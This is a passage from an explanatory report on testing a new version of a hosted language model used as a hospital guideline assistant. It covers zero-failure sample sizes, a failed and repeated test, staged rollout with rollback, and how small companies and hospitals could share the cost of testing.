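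A predetermined change control plan would let a medical device company make agreed changes without a new assessment each time. By July 2026 a draft UK regulation provided for such plans, but only for devices that need an outside assessment.

### A new version of the hosted model

Suppose the vendor releases example-llm-2027-03-01 and the maker wants to switch to it before the vendor retires the old version in August 2027. Before testing, the maker and the hospital agree to tolerate a rate of unsafe answers of at most 0.5%. They set the limit first because they might be tempted to choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

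The calculation that gave 300,000 answers for an advertised rate of one in 100,000 also works in reverse. It gives the highest true rate, $p$, that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with no unsafe answers in $n$ independent tests:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Answers reviewed, none unsafe | True rates ruled out |
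|---|---|
| 60 | Above about 5% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 600 | Above about 0.5% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

The maker therefore needs 600 answers. It draws the questions at random from recent use on the wards, after removing patients' details. Six hundred versions of the examplaban question would be a large enough sample but would not test answers about antibiotics. Two clinicians each spend about two minutes reviewing every answer, for a total of 40 hours. The maker also runs every question that has ever caused an unsafe answer, including the one about the 88-year-old, and the new model has to answer them all correctly.

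The reviewers find one unsafe answer among the 600, in which the new model gave the conditions for only the first of two recommendations in a passage. The highest failure rate consistent with one failure is about $4.7/n$, or 0.8%, so the new version misses the target. The maker rewrites the system prompt and tests again on 600 fresh questions, because it wrote the new prompt to fix a failure in the old set. The retest produces no unsafe answers.

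A maker who kept drawing new test sets until one showed no failures would be misled about the product's failure rate. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, each set of 600 would have a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance of getting at least one such set in five attempts would be more than 20%. The safety case should therefore list every attempt and what the maker changed between attempts.

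Both safety officers approve the switch in stages. For two weeks, the new version answers real questions in the background while doctors see only the old version's answers. One ward then uses the new version for a month before the rest of the hospital does. The old version stays ready until the vendor retires it, and the hospital switches back if the new version gives a confirmed unsafe answer that the old one would have avoided.

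Even a test that finds no unsafe answers leaves considerable uncertainty. At 1,000 answers a month, a rate of 0.5% would mean five unsafe answers a month. If the old model's true rate was 0.1%, the new model could be several times worse and still pass. For the most dangerous drugs, showing the full original recommendation below every answer might be a better option for the maker than paying for thousands more reviews.

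### Can small companies and hospitals afford this?

Forty hours of clinicians' time is a lot for a company with ten employees, and the failed first attempt doubled it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of collecting new expert ratings each time models change makes it hard to keep comparisons up to date. A hospital with forty AI products could not test each one this way.

Sharing test questions would reduce the cost. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, but these are American, and public questions can end up in a model's training data. A set that English hospitals maintained together, with some questions kept secret, would suit the invented assistant better. In the second phase, the MHRA considered shared reference data for AI that reads tissue samples, but left open who would own the data and keep them current. It also warned that a dataset becomes less reliable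 if companies use it both to develop a product and to assess it.

LLM judges cost far less than clinicians, but the MHRA considers them insufficient on their own, and the faithfulness score in the NICE study missed the kind of omission that made answers unsafe. LLM judges could still help with screening if clinicians reviewed every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The $3/n$ rule would then apply only to the random sample.

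The maker can also match the testing to the risk, as the change table does. Fifty questions are enough for a routine library update, and a product that only finds and displays guidelines needs less clinical review than one that works out doses for individual patients. A company that can't afford to test children's doses can leave those doses out of the product. Some paperwork can also be dropped. NHS England has cut the number of questions on its assessment form for digital products by 25%, partly by removing those that other checks already cover.

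Regulatory sandboxes help only a few companies directly. The AI Airlock accepted five of 40 applicants in its pilot and seven of 51 in its second phase. Some participants complained about the short timetable and the administrative work. Other companies can still use the published methods for free. For example, the maker of the hypothetical assistant could use AutoMedica's blinded comparison and add a count of incomplete answers.

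Dividing the testing between the maker and the hospitals probably saves the most work. If the maker has forty hospital customers, it can test the national guidelines once and send all of them the results, which would take about one hour of review per hospital. Each hospital then has to test only its own protocols. Fifty answers without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so the hospital should use its fifty questions on the protocols that could do the most harm, such as P-17.
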